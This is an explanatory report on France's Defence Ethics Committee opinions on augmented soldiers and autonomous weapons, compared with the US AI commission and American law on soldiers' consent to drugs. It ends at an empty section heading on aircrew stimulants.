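# Augmented soldiers, human-machine teaming and AI weapons: the limits set by France's Defence Ethics Committee and the position of the United States

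## The French committee, the American commission and the basic terms

Human-machine teaming means dividing a military mission between people and machines that sense, advise or act. Armed forces also try to improve soldiers' own abilities with drugs, implants or better equipment. France and the United States have each asked an advisory body how far to take this work. The French body is the Defence Ethics Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense), 18 people who have advised the armed forces minister since January 2020. The American body was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 and which published its final report in 2021. Neither had the power to make binding rules, but readers have often mistaken their texts for national policy.

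### The Defence Ethics Committee

Florence Parly, then France's armed forces minister, promised an ethics committee when she presented her ministry's AI strategy on 5 April 2019. She created it by an order of 17 July, published in the Bulletin officiel des armées as *Arrêté portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019). The order asks the committee to consider ethical questions about defence, in particular those raised by new military technologies and by changes in the profession of arms. Its remit excludes the direct conduct of operations and any ongoing litigation that concerns the ministry.

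The minister appoints all 18 members for three years, renewable once. The president must come from outside the ministry's active staff, and the vice-president is a general officer. Of the other sixteen, the chief of the defence staff proposes four, the head of the procurement agency two and the ministry's secretary-general for administration two. Six more are chosen for their professional, scientific or academic expertise. Bernard Pêcheur, president since 2020, is a senior jurist from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. According to the Defence Ethics Committee's list of members, the committee that took office in March 2023 also included a former chief of the army staff, a neurologist, a fighter pilot who had commanded a drone squadron, a historian, a specialist in Russian cyberspace and a former head of the Crédit Mutuel banking group.

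The minister and the same three officials who propose members can put questions to the committee, and the committee's president can also decide to take one up unasked. Parly set the first two questions herself. In her launch speech, *Lancement du comité d'éthique de la Défense*, Parly (2020) asked for a first answer on "augmented soldiers" within four months and initial guidance on autonomous weapons by the summer. The committee took longer on both, dating its opinions September 2020 and April 2021. In the same speech, she settled part of the second question in advance by telling the members that France would never leave a life-or-death decision to a fully autonomous machine beyond human control.

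The president selects seven members to prepare each file. The full committee then deliberates in private, with at least two-thirds of its members present, and sends its opinion to the minister, who decides whether to publish it. Pêcheur told members of parliament in December 2025 that all seven opinions to date were public and that the next would deal with high-intensity warfare, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2025).

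The committee has some independence, since Parly asked its members to speak freely and they can choose their own subjects. But the minister picks the members and controls publication, and several of them are serving officers or ministry officials. Pêcheur said part of the committee's purpose was to help the forces keep their operational superiority while preserving their values. A committee with that purpose seems more likely to attach conditions to a technology than to tell France to do without it.

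The founding order gives the committee no power to authorise, forbid or punish anything. French soldiers are bound instead by law. Pêcheur reminded the Assemblée nationale that the defence code obliges them to respect the laws and customs of war and international conventions, and that the penal code punishes war crimes. The ministry treated the committee's 2021 opinion on autonomy in weapons as advisory. The trade publication ActuIA reported that the minister would comment on it only once her departments had absorbed its conclusions.

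### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

The American commission had a wider subject than the French committee, which deals only with ethics, and it existed for a shorter time. Congress created it in Section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 and asked it to recommend to the President and Congress how to advance AI for the country's security and defence needs. The topics listed in the act included national competitiveness, research investment, workforce training, data standards, the risks of military use and ethical concerns.

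Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, who were technologists, business executives, academics and national security professionals. They reached consensus on the text of NSCAI's *Final Report*, which has 16 chapters of recommendations and accompanying "Blueprints for Action". Some of the blueprints contain draft legislation and draft executive orders, which have no force until Congress passes them or the President signs them. Congress adopted some of the commission's earlier proposals in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021.

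The two bodies also differed in how openly they worked. The French committee meets in private. The NSCAI, a federal advisory committee, held five public plenary sessions, about 15 hours in all, and streamed them live. It posted more than 700 pages of draft material for comment and released over 2,500 pages in response to freedom of information requests. Journalists could therefore report what individual commissioners said in discussion, and one commissioner's remark became much better known than most of the report.

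### A "go-ahead" and a "moral imperative"

Robert Work, the commission's vice-chairman and a former US deputy defence secretary, made that remark at a public meeting in January 2021. He raised the hypothesis that autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than people in battle, and called it "a moral imperative" to at least pursue that hypothesis. Pursuing a hypothesis means building and testing things to find out whether it is true, and it may turn out to be false. Some headlines overstated his claim, presenting it as a finding by the whole panel that the United States had a moral duty to develop AI weapons.

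A few weeks earlier, news coverage had similarly oversimplified the French committee's position. CNN's *French army gets ethical go-ahead for bionic soldiers* (2020) reported that the armed forces "now have permission" to develop augmented soldiers, but the committee is advisory and cannot give permission. In its opinion on augmented soldiers, the Defence Ethics Committee (2020) wrote that research "must not be inhibited", because the French forces might otherwise fall behind, and it attached conditions to that advice. IRSEM, the armed forces ministry's own research institute, also read the opinion this way. In *Defense Law France*, it described the exercise as setting the framework and conditions under which France could consider enhancing soldiers.

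Armed forces minister Florence Parly immediately took up the Defence Ethics Committee's 2020 opinion on augmented soldiers. In a December 2020 speech, which the Ministère des Armées published, she presented several of the recommendations as guides for the ministry's action and summed up the position as not saying no to the augmented soldier, but choosing the terms. The committee's *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* (2025) refers to "the ministry's doctrine" on the subject, with a footnote to the 2020 opinion. The advice had therefore become policy, though a later minister can change it.

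### Three ways of joining a soldier to a machine

Discussions of "bionic soldiers" and "killer robots" tend to mix up quite different things. One infantry scene can show the differences. Suppose a French squad is keeping watch at night from a Griffon, an armoured troop carrier, and someone may be moving at the edge of a wood two kilometres away.

The army could change the soldier's body. A doctor might give a soldier on watch a drug against fatigue or, more speculatively, a surgeon might place a chip under the skin to exchange data with a vehicle. The soldier would still look, judge and fire. The difficulties concern consent, health and what happens afterwards, since the soldier goes home with the implant. The Defence Ethics Committee defined augmentation as interventions that cross the "body barrier", including certain substances and preventive medication, but not equipment. Jean-Baptiste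 Jeangène Vilmer, a philosopher and jurist who was then a member, explained in an interview with Philosophie Magazine (2021) that equipment, training and stress management also improve a soldier's abilities but did not yet seem to affect bodily integrity, though he acknowledged that this could change.

Parly said that France would rather integrate a chip into a uniform than implant it under the skin. Only the implanted chip would count as augmentation in the French sense, even if both did the same work. English-language writers often count both as "enhancement".

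An army can also connect soldiers to a network without altering their bodies. France already does this in the Griffon, a vehicle with six cameras, more than a crew can easily follow. A French system named DeMAIA searches the images for equipment or people up to three kilometres from the sensors, even along the edge of a wood. The Defence Ethics Committee explained in 2025 that the system draws a red rectangle on the screen when it detects something. DeMAIA is a decision support system, so a person still decides whether to shoot. But that person now acts on evidence that software has selected, and may stop looking carefully at the parts of the screen without a rectangle. In its 2022 opinion on the digital environment of combatants, the committee regarded such tools as an ethical asset in principle, because they can make decisions more relevant and actions more precise. It also listed the new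 questions they raise about the decision process, human responsibility and mastery of the tools.

The third possibility is to give tasks to the weapon itself. If the Griffon carried a gun that the squad leader could set to find and fire on enemy vehicles along that wood until dawn, no one would approve each shot. People would instead choose the place, duration and type of target beforehand, and judge that no civilian vehicle was likely to pass.

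US policy and France's Defence Ethics Committee classify this gun differently. In US policy it is an autonomous weapon system, because once activated it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) places a gun limited in this way among "partially autonomous" weapons. It keeps the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" for a machine that can change its own rules of operation and act without human command assessing the situation. A French official who rejects autonomous weapons and an American official who defends them may therefore have different machines in mind. *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2026), published on the French government's information site Vie publique, includes a passage from a parliamentary report that makes a related distinction. The passage defines automation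 as the execution of pre-programmed actions under an operator's rules, and autonomy as a system's capacity to determine how it acts, or even to assign itself a mission.

Engineers can combine all three forms, as they would in an implant that receives a target from the network and releases a weapon.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs the squad's fire whichever arrangement the squad uses. It applies to both sides in a war, regardless of who started it. Three of its rules recur in nearly every argument about military AI.

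*Distinction* requires those who fight to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. When the software detects a person and draws a red rectangle around the figure, the Griffon's crew still has to judge whether that person is a fighter, a farmer or a fighter trying to surrender, and the answer can change within seconds.

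*Proportionality* prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule sets no numerical limit, and civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit of measurement. If a machine-gun team is firing from a farmhouse with a family in the cellar, the commander has to weigh the expected harm to the family against the advantage of stopping the gun, using the information available at the time.

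"Proportionality" also has a looser use, which causes confusion. In her launch speech, Parly spoke of proportionality between the means forces employ and the effects they seek. That is closer to what the French military calls the controlled use of force, the duty to use only as much force as the mission requires. A soldier can satisfy one sense of proportionality and violate the other. For example, a single well-aimed shell may be the least force that will do the job but still put too many civilians at risk.

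*Precaution* is the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce incidental harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel or suspend is difficult to apply to any weapon that acts for hours after its last human instruction, because a person or a system has to notice that the situation has changed.

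In 2025 the Defence Ethics Committee repeated an earlier ministry task force's view that AI can improve discrimination between combatants and non-combatants and help forces control the effects of their weapons. This view concerns what the technology makes possible, and it needs to be tested for each system.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

A state should do part of that testing in its Article 36 review, which is named after an article of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under that article, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the treaty does not require it to publish the result.

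This procedure is a little awkward to apply to AI. The Defence Ethics Committee considers that an AI technology is not in itself a weapon, so no treaty could ban it as one. However, some military uses of AI may amount to means or methods of combat whose effects nobody can limit, which the law of armed conflict prohibits. DeMAIA illustrates the difficulty because it only draws rectangles and does not fire, but may in practice determine where the gun points. The committee therefore stressed the value of an end-to-end legal review whenever a system used by the forces includes AI, above all for identification, classification and opening fire.

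A software update can change what a weapon does after its legal review. French procedure provides for reviews while a weapon is being prepared and produced, and again during its operational life if new components or a change of doctrine alter its functions enough to put the earlier legal opinion in doubt. The committee recommended adapting these reviews to the new problems that AI raises and left the details to the ministry.

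France joined Additional Protocol I in 2001 and is therefore bound by Article 36. The United States is not a party because it signed the protocol in 1977 but has never ratified it. Washington still accepts distinction, proportionality and precaution in attack as customary law, which binds states without a treaty, although it disputes some of the protocol's wording. American military lawyers also review new weapons, which the Pentagon first required in 1974, three years before Article 36 existed. These reviews rest on the department's own policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite, whereas France would have to withdraw from the protocol to end its treaty duty to review weapons.

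## France's 2020 opinion on augmented soldiers

Florence Parly asked the Defence Ethics Committee to consider the question of augmented soldiers on 10 January 2020. The members debated their answer in plenary session on 1 July, Parly received it on 18 September, and the ministry published it on 4 December. The *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* is about thirty pages long and contains 13 principles and 17 guidelines, the last six of which are prohibitions.

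The committee drew up what it called an analytical grid, a set of tests that the ministry can apply to any proposed augmentation, including ones not yet developed, instead of assessing drugs and devices one at a time. The grid covers the army, the navy and the air force, but not the National Gendarmerie, a police force with military status.

### The body barrier

The committee accepted that weapons and protective equipment are augmentations in a loose sense, but it limited the opinion to interventions that cross the body barrier. These include prostheses and implants, which can improve an existing ability, such as night vision, or add a new one, such as a direct link to a weapon. They also include vaccines, preventive antimalarial tablets, and substances that hold off tiredness, stress or pain. The committee's examples included modafinil, a narcolepsy medicine that also keeps healthy people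 awake.

Virtual reality headsets and drone pilots' control stations fall outside the definition because they leave the body intact. Exoskeletons, frames worn over the body to help carry heavy loads, are also excluded unless they require surgery, for example to implant a device in the brain that controls the frame. The committee treated neurofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their brain activity by watching a display of it, as a borderline case because it is non-invasive and the soldier takes part knowingly.

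The committee does not count surgery to repair an injured soldier as augmentation, though it asked for special attention when the repaired soldier ends up performing better than colleagues. It did not consider treatment that people obtain privately, such as surgery for short sight, unless it is connected with their military duty. Military doctors can detect any effects of such treatment at the medical examination on entry or at later fitness checks.

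The body-barrier test covers a malaria tablet as well as a brain implant, but not a headset that overloads a soldier with information. In *Les régimes qui créeront des soldats augmentés ‘sans limites’* (Larmagnac-Matheron, 2021), committee member Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, speaking for himself, said that crossing the body barrier was not a sufficient criterion for judging an augmentation. Many invasive products pose no ethical problem, he said, while a helmet or glasses could narrow soldiers' attention or make them overconfident. He defended the barrier mainly on grounds of reversibility, since soldiers can take off glasses but an operation on the cornea is much harder to undo. The barrier therefore determined only which augmentations the committee examined, and whether each one is acceptable depends on the rest of the grid.

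### Ten years ahead, and the case for research

The committee looked about ten years ahead, roughly the span of two military planning laws, because it thought a thirty-year forecast could soon be out of date or could block a technology too early. An appendix lists 16 examples presented by the research centre of the Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan military academy. The French forces already had seven of them: vaccines, antimalarial drugs and various substances for alertness and recovery or against fatigue, stress and pain. They had none of the six kinds of implant listed, which included chips for locating friendly soldiers, devices that release a drug when stress rises too high, and implants for deep brain stimulation. The committee stressed that it was not recommending any of these.

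The committee still wanted research to remain open. Drawing on France's 2017 strategic review, which described adversaries gaining access to advanced technology, it feared that the country would fall behind. It also feared a loss of standing among allies. The committee further argued that augmentation could benefit soldiers. Those with a better command of their surroundings might suffer less trauma, and more alert soldiers might pay closer attention to proportionality and to protected persons. This is plausible, since exhausted people make mistakes, but the committee offered no trial or field evidence for it.

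The argument about falling behind depends on what rivals are doing, which was hard to check. Shortly before the opinion came out, John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that China had experimented on its own soldiers, hoping to enhance them biologically. CNN reported that the Chinese foreign ministry condemned the article and told American politicians to stop spreading lies.

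Augmentation researchers must respect medical ethics and the six prohibitions. The ministry's Committee for the Protection of Persons, which reviews research on human subjects, must oversee their work.

### Six prohibitions

The committee would forbid anything that might undermine the controlled use of force, make soldiers less humane or violate human dignity, and it called these prohibitions red lines. Its main worry was a drug that removes inhibitions. Soldiers who feel no fear, compassion or doubt may use more force than they need, mistreat people the law protects and fail to recognise an unlawful order. They may also misjudge danger and expose their own group. The committee wrote that such a substance could turn a soldier into "a mere technician of death". The requirement to respect dignity protects soldiers as well as enemies, because French constitutional law forbids degrading any person.

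This line is hard to draw in practice. The French forces already have substances that reduce stress, and the committee listed preventing post-traumatic stress as a possible aim of augmentation. A pill that calms a frightened soldier may also reduce the hesitation that would have prevented a bad shot. The committee left it to doctors and commanders to determine when calming a soldier starts to remove that hesitation.

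The committee also ruled out any cognitive augmentation that would affect the free will soldiers must have when they fire. It did not reject cognitive augmentation in general, and listed better perception and analysis among the operational advantages it hoped for. A drug that keeps a sniper awake leaves the decision to fire with the sniper, but an implant that produced an urge to fire or suppressed second thoughts would take that decision away. The ban fits French military law, which forbids soldiers to carry out an order that breaks national or international law, because soldiers can fulfil that duty only if they are able to refuse. A court would also have difficulty blaming soldiers for a shot that an implant had in effect caused, and responsibility would shift towards whoever designed the device or ordered its use.

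Many things, including tiredness and caffeine, affect a decision without taking it over, and the committee set no threshold between the two. In December 2025, José Gonzalez, a member of parliament, raised the question again with committee president Bernard Pêcheur. Gonzalez asked about soldiers whose AI picks out threats faster than they can think, and whether the committee had identified cognitive red lines beyond which a person no longer controls the decision. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the hearing, Pêcheur gave advice on training, ergonomics and the responsibility of command but named no such line.

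A related prohibition covers augmentations that could lead soldiers to breach their disciplinary obligations. French military discipline requires soldiers to obey orders, but also to treat protected persons humanely and refuse unlawful orders. A soldier would breach it by ignoring an order to cease fire or by obeying an order to kill prisoners. A drug that made soldiers more compliant could therefore be as unacceptable as one that made them reckless.

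The committee relied on article 16-4 of the civil code to ban eugenic and genetic practices, and it accepted no exception for military need. The passages it quoted forbid the organised selection of people and human cloning. The committee's own ban is wider, covering any genetic practice intended to augment soldiers, and would presumably rule out editing the muscle cells of an adult volunteer.

The committee would also prohibit anything that could jeopardise a soldier's place in society or return to civilian life. Soldiers remain citizens, and the defence code entitles those who leave the forces to the means to take up civilian work. In one of the committee's two hypothetical examples, a soldier who has lost an arm wears a prosthesis that is also a weapon and cannot be removed. In the other, a soldier has become so used to an augmentation during an operation that civilian life without it is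 intolerable.

The last red line bars the forces from using an augmentation before researching its impacts and side effects, even on soldiers who agree to it. The committee called inadmissible any argument that soldiers accept the risk of death anyway, because the forces still have a duty to protect their health. The rule does not require products to be licensed. French military doctors have a specific power to prescribe substances that do not yet have market authorisation, and the committee did not propose to remove it.

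### Conditions for everything else

An augmentation that crosses none of these lines still has to pass a series of assessments. The high command, advised by military doctors, weighs the operational benefit against risks such as addiction and harm to other bodily functions. A pill that suppresses hunger, for example, does not remove the need to eat and may weaken a soldier's survival instinct. Electronic devices could also be hacked. The committee pointed out that pacemakers and insulin pumps had already proved vulnerable.

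Commanders must also work out what an augmentation adds compared with other ways of doing the same job. The committee asked, for instance, whether retinal surgery or a night-vision drug should ever replace night-vision binoculars, and whether sport might be preferable to substances that artificially boost strength. This requirement is probably the most demanding of the softer conditions. Binoculars need no medical follow-up and the army can replace them when a better model appears, so an invasive alternative would have to be much more effective to be worth choosing.

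The committee recommended seeking reversibility in every case, though it admitted that nobody can guarantee it. Military doctors should take part throughout, from the first tolerance tests to follow-up in civilian life, and can exclude soldiers who are prone to addiction. After some operations, the French forces hold a transition period before soldiers go home. The committee thought this period could also help soldiers lose the habit of an augmentation.

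The committee said each augmentation needs its own written doctrine setting out its purpose, the conditions of use and who is responsible for what. It also tried to stop augmentation from becoming a way to save money, saying the ministry should not use it to justify smaller forces, less training or, barring exceptional circumstances, longer hours on duty.

Under the opinion, soldiers in the same unit who have the same qualifications and mission should generally receive the same augmentation, unless they are medically unfit for it. The committee feared that augmented soldiers would see the others as a hindrance or a danger. It also feared that the others would feel pressure to be augmented too, which France's national bioethics committee had earlier called "implicit coercion". Some might even ask surgeons to replace a healthy limb with a stronger artificial one. Equal treatment prevents a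 split between two classes of soldier but makes refusing harder, because a single refusal breaks the group's uniformity.

### Consent and orders

French civil law requires consent before a medical intervention, as do the professional rules of military doctors, but soldiers also have a duty to obey. The committee made consent the general rule, allowed justified exceptions, and asked the authorities to formally define when commanders could override it. It said the decision should depend on the kind of augmentation, its risks, the expected benefit and the circumstances.

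The forces must always inform soldiers of an augmentation's risks before they receive it, even when it is given under orders, and must keep a traceable record of what they told them. They must also monitor those soldiers over the long term, since knowledge of an augmentation's effects may change years later.

The committee drew on existing examples of compulsory and optional treatment. French soldiers must accept vaccination and treatment that protects them against diseases such as malaria, but they can refuse substances that alter alertness. The committee reasoned that refusing caffeine would not endanger operations, because many soldiers have enough natural stamina to manage without it. Its evidence came from Harmattan, the French operation in Libya in 2011. According to an analysis by a Dr Gras in a military guide to managing sleep, 37% of the air force pilots involved did not take slow-release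 caffeine, even though they were flying at night.

More than a third of the pilots did without caffeine, but that figure does not show whether they flew as well as those who took it. Pilots who felt they needed caffeine presumably chose to take it.

The committee's reasoning makes the right to refuse an augmentation depend on how much refusing would harm the forces. It required consent for alertness substances "at this stage", when saying no did little harm to a mission. A drug that made a decisive difference on a long night flight would give commanders a reason to insist, so soldiers may be free to decline only the augmentations that matter least to the forces.

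Parly described the vaccine rule a little differently in the December 2020 speech that the Ministère des Armées published. She said the ministry would not leave a soldier who had refused a required vaccine in a theatre of operations. The soldier in her example can refuse the vaccine but loses the deployment. This is milder than compulsory treatment, though a career soldier might not see it as much of a choice.

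### A brain implant that controls an armed drone

In its discussion of the law, the committee mentioned a brain implant for controlling an armed drone, but it did not decide whether France should ever build one. Almost every part of the grid would apply to such a device.

An implant for flying a drone is clearly within the opinion's scope, because a surgeon has to open the skull or at least enter the body to install it, and it gives the soldier an ability that nobody has by nature. The opinion would not cover the same soldier flying the same drone from a control station.

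The committee wanted the ministry to consider the need for a legal review at the start of any project. It found it hard to liken an augmented soldier to a weapon, but saw two ways in which international humanitarian law could apply to the augmentation itself. A weapon built into a prosthesis is a means of warfare because its designers intend it to injure or destroy. The committee classed the drone implant, which injures no one directly, as a method of warfare, a term it applied to augmentations whose use is integral to an offensive capability. Either classification requires an Article 36 review, which the ministry conducts under an instruction of October 2019. Early review is especially important for an implant, because an unfavourable result after the operation would come too late for the recipient.

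Whether the device respects the soldier's free will in firing would depend on its design. A device that turns signals from the soldier's brain into steering commands would probably pass if releasing a weapon took a separate, deliberate act. If the drone fired at the first neural sign of an intention, the soldier would lose the chance to reconsider. An implant that also sent signals into the brain, perhaps to draw attention to a possible target, would be harder still to defend, because the soldier might be unable to tell the machine's prompting from a personal judgement.

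The other red lines would slow the project down. Researchers would have to study the implant's effects before anyone used it on operations, and show that a veteran could live normally with the device removed or permanently switched off.

The high command would then have to compare the implant with the screen and hand controls that drone pilots already use. The benefit would need to be large enough to justify surgery, possible rejection of the device and a connection that an enemy might attack. The most obvious benefit would be faster reactions, which a pilot may seldom need while a drone circles over an area for hours.

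The requirement of consent would be difficult to override while a pilot without an implant could do the same work. The committee also left a legal obstacle unresolved. The civil code article it quotes requires consent, but it also forbids interference with the body except for medical necessity or, exceptionally, to treat another person. A healthy pilot has no medical need for an implant that links to a drone. The committee explained how military status can limit the requirement of consent, but not how an implant with no therapeutic purpose would meet the other condition. Even a volunteer might therefore be unable to have one lawfully.

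The grid would probably allow laboratory work on this implant but rule out its use in service for the foreseeable future. Most of the objections would come from comparing the implant with existing controls, before anyone had to decide what free will requires.

### Iron Man and Spider-Man

The committee accepted that invasive augmentation could be justified, but Parly, presenting its work in December 2020, said it was not on the agenda of the French armed forces. In a widely reported line, she said yes to Iron Man's armour and no to the augmentation and genetic mutation of Spider-Man. She said the forces had no invasive augmentation beyond caffeine and vaccination, though the committee's appendix also mentions antimalarials and painkillers.

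Parly's speech was stricter than the opinion on some points. She promised always to look for alternatives that stay outside the body, whereas the committee wanted commanders to compare an invasive augmentation with the alternatives. She also said that augmentations would have to be reversible, while the committee had written that the forces should seek reversibility. She described two equipment projects: a vibrating belt that would let two soldiers, or a soldier and a dog, communicate in darkness or loud noise, and a radar for detecting someone behind a wall.

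The superhero line leaves out the difficult part of the opinion. Iron Man's suit is equipment, which the committee had excluded from its subject, and Spider-Man's mutation is genetic, which it had forbidden outright. Most of the opinion deals with drugs, prostheses and implants, which fall between the two.

The opinion and the speech are compatible because the committee was setting conditions for the next ten years, while Parly was describing the ministry's plans in 2020. Those plans are easier to change than the committee's limits. In the same speech, Parly warned that others did not share France's scruples and that the country had to prepare for such a future. She added that the opinion could change.

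### The objection in *Le Monde*

On 5 January 2021 a philosopher, a medical ethicist and a professor of nanomedicine attacked the opinion in *Le Monde*. In *Soldat « augmenté », humain minoré*, Bensaude-Vincent, Hirsch and Kostarelos (2021) objected first to what they saw as the committee's reasoning, that France had to alter its soldiers because other countries were doing so. They thought that a democracy facing opponents who disregard human values should hold to its own, and that a change affecting human dignity called for consultation, including internationally.

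Jeangène Vilmer's interview two months later is the closest thing to a reply. He argued that ethics requires looking for the lesser evil in a world of rival powers, some of which would probably field modified soldiers whatever France did. He said France needed research to recognise such soldiers and develop countermeasures, but did not have to copy them. He told Larmagnac-Matheron that regimes which augmented soldiers without limits would create health, discipline and consent problems for themselves, which opponents could exploit.

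This is a good argument for studying augmentation, and it separates research from use more clearly than the opinion does. But the committee justified research by saying that French forces must not fall behind in capability, and studying a device does not prevent that unless the army also uses it. The critics' reading of the opinion was therefore reasonable, even if one committee member had a more restrained policy in mind.

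The committee made consent the rule, demanded a justification for each exception and banned some augmentations even for volunteers. Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues therefore overstated their case when they wrote that, under the opinion, no principle would prevent the forces from imposing interventions on soldiers' bodies or minds. They also invoked the Nuremberg code, which judges drew up in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, but that code concerns experiments on human beings, and the committee had left research under the usual ethical review. They did find a weakness in the opinion. Apart from its red lines, it sets no limit on the risk or invasiveness of what a commander may order, so the exceptions to consent could reach well beyond vaccines.

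Critics' deepest objection was that augmentation would improve soldiers' performance by reducing what makes them human, including their sensitivity and capacity for judgement. The committee shared that fear and set two of its red lines to guard against this. The two sides disagree about whether medicine can relieve stress and trauma without affecting conscience, which is partly an empirical question. Pierre Bourgois, a researcher at the ministry's institute IRSEM, pointed out in *Yes to Iron Man, No to Spiderman!* (2021) that enhancements affecting soldiers' memories could make peace harder to achieve after a war.

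Finally, the critics thought the subject too important for one committee attached to the armed forces. They wanted a parliamentary debate and an international text to govern biomedical interventions on soldiers. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* (2020) records that Pêcheur presented the opinion to the defence committee on 9 December 2020, in a session open to the press that lasted under two hours. But a hearing gives members of parliament no say over the text, and it falls well short of what the three critics wanted.

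### What followed, up to 2026

The committee had called for periodic reassessment of its opinion, and Parly had promised regular reviews. By December 2025, no revised version had appeared. The 2020 text was still the only one on augmented soldiers among the seven opinions that Pêcheur listed for the Assemblée nationale that month. Bourgois had understood the commitment to mean an update about every ten years, which would make the review due around 2030. That is slow for a field in which, as Parly mentioned in 2020, an American start-up hoped to raise people's cognitive abilities with tiny electrodes in the brain.

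On 18 January 2021 Parly asked the Comité d'éthique de la défense for an opinion on combatants' digital environment. The opinion, issued the following year, covers headsets and data links, which the 2020 opinion had left out because they do not cross the body barrier.

Outside the committee, IRSEM published a longer study of augmented soldiers in June 2021. *L'Enjeu du soldat augmenté pour les puissances démocratiques* (Bourgois, 2021) examines what they mean for democratic powers, with the United States as its main case.

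Some members of parliament wanted to move faster. In an amendment to the 2024–2030 military programming bill, published by the Assemblée nationale, they called for further research and wider use of augmented soldiers so that France would not fall behind. They made this conditional on the committee's recommendations, including a risk-benefit analysis, a doctrine for each augmentation and respect for the soldier's free will. However, they did not keep the committee's careful definition. They defined augmented soldiers as those whose physical and cognitive abilities are increased by technology, which would include soldiers wearing an ordinary exoskeleton.

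Parly's preference for equipment seems to have lasted. By September 2026, the French army had been running 18 local centres for over a year under its Laboratoire du combat futur (future combat laboratory). The centres focus on drones, artificial intelligence and ideas from units in the field, according to Boero (2026) in *L'armée de Terre mise sur 18 laboratoires locaux*.

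## Soldier enhancement in the United States, Britain and NATO

American rules on altering soldiers' bodies have developed piecemeal, mostly from disputes over particular drugs. They deal mainly with who can require a soldier to take a drug. The French opinion on augmented soldiers also covers what the forces should never do, even to a volunteer. Britain and Germany have jointly published a think-tank paper, and NATO has adopted a strategy. Most of these texts use "enhancement" or "augmentation" broadly, to include wearable equipment.

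### Consent to unapproved drugs

Section 1107 of Title 10 of the US Code applies when the defence secretary "requests or requires" members of the armed forces to take an investigational drug, or an approved drug for a use not on its label. The secretary must first tell them in writing the drug's status, why they are being asked to take it and its possible side effects. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, treats the drug as investigational, drug law also requires their consent, a requirement only the President can waive.

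Congress reached this position in stages. In 1990, before the Gulf War, the FDA let its commissioner decide that obtaining soldiers' consent was not feasible in some combat situations, and the Pentagon relied on that power to give soldiers tablets against nerve gas. The first version of section 1107, passed in 1997, allowed the Pentagon to notify soldiers up to 30 days after the first dose. A year later Congress required written notice beforehand and moved the power to waive consent to the President. The FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999) revoked the 1990 rule.

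A waiver must concern a particular military operation, and the President must determine in writing that obtaining consent is not in the interests of national security. The law originally allowed two other grounds, that consent was not feasible or that it was contrary to the soldier's best interests. Congress narrowed the power by removing both in 2004, but the remaining ground is the one that courts are least likely to question.

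Executive Order 13139, which President Clinton signed in September 1999, added a demanding procedure for obtaining a waiver. The defence secretary must make the request personally, describe the threat and supply the minutes and voting record of the ethics board that reviewed the drug. The FDA commissioner then assesses the evidence, and the President's national security and science advisers give a joint opinion. The Pentagon must publish a notice of any waiver as soon as secrecy allows, and the waiver expires after a year at most.

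The French committee asked the authorities to define when commanders could override consent. American law defines this for only a small class of products, and it reserves the decision for an authority far above any commander. The executive order concerns vaccines, antidotes and treatments against weapons and disease, and section 1107 covers only drugs, so it would not apply to a brain implant. Section 980 of the same title generally bars the Pentagon from paying for experiments on people who have not consented, but it no longer protects them once the research is over.

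### The anthrax vaccine in court

The Pentagon began compulsory vaccination against anthrax in 1998, and some of those who refused were disciplined or left the forces. The vaccine had been licensed since 1970, when the main concern was workers who caught anthrax through the skin from wool and hides. The Pentagon wanted protection from spores that an enemy might spread through the air. Six anonymous plaintiffs sued in *Doe v. Rumsfeld*, arguing that the licence did not cover inhaled anthrax, so section 1107 entitled them to refuse.

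Judge Emmet Sullivan, of the federal district court in Washington, agreed in December 2003 and temporarily stopped the compulsory programme because the President had signed no waiver. Eight days later the FDA declared the vaccine effective regardless of how a person caught the disease, and the judge lifted most of his order. In October 2004 he stopped the programme again because the FDA had not given the public a proper chance to comment. The Pentagon then offered the vaccine to volunteers under an emergency authorisation. After completing the full procedure, the FDA confirmed its view in December 2005. The Pentagon announced a return to compulsory vaccination in 2006, and an appeals court upheld the FDA's decision in 2009.

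The litigation showed that soldiers could enforce section 1107, but that it gave them little protection once the FDA had made its decision. They then lost the right to refuse the vaccine, although neither the vaccine nor their objection to it had changed. An American soldier's right to refuse depends largely on whether the FDA has approved a product for the intended use, whereas the French opinion of 2020 bases the right on an augmentation's risks and how much the mission needs it.

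People can normally refuse products that the FDA has authorised only for emergency use, but section 1107a of the US Code lets the President remove that option for the armed forces. The Pentagon did not rely on this power during the coronavirus pandemic. It made vaccination compulsory in August 2021, after the FDA had fully licensed one of the vaccines. Congress ended the mandate from January 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the forces to offer reinstatement to people they had discharged solely for refusing the vaccine.

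### Stimulants for aircrew

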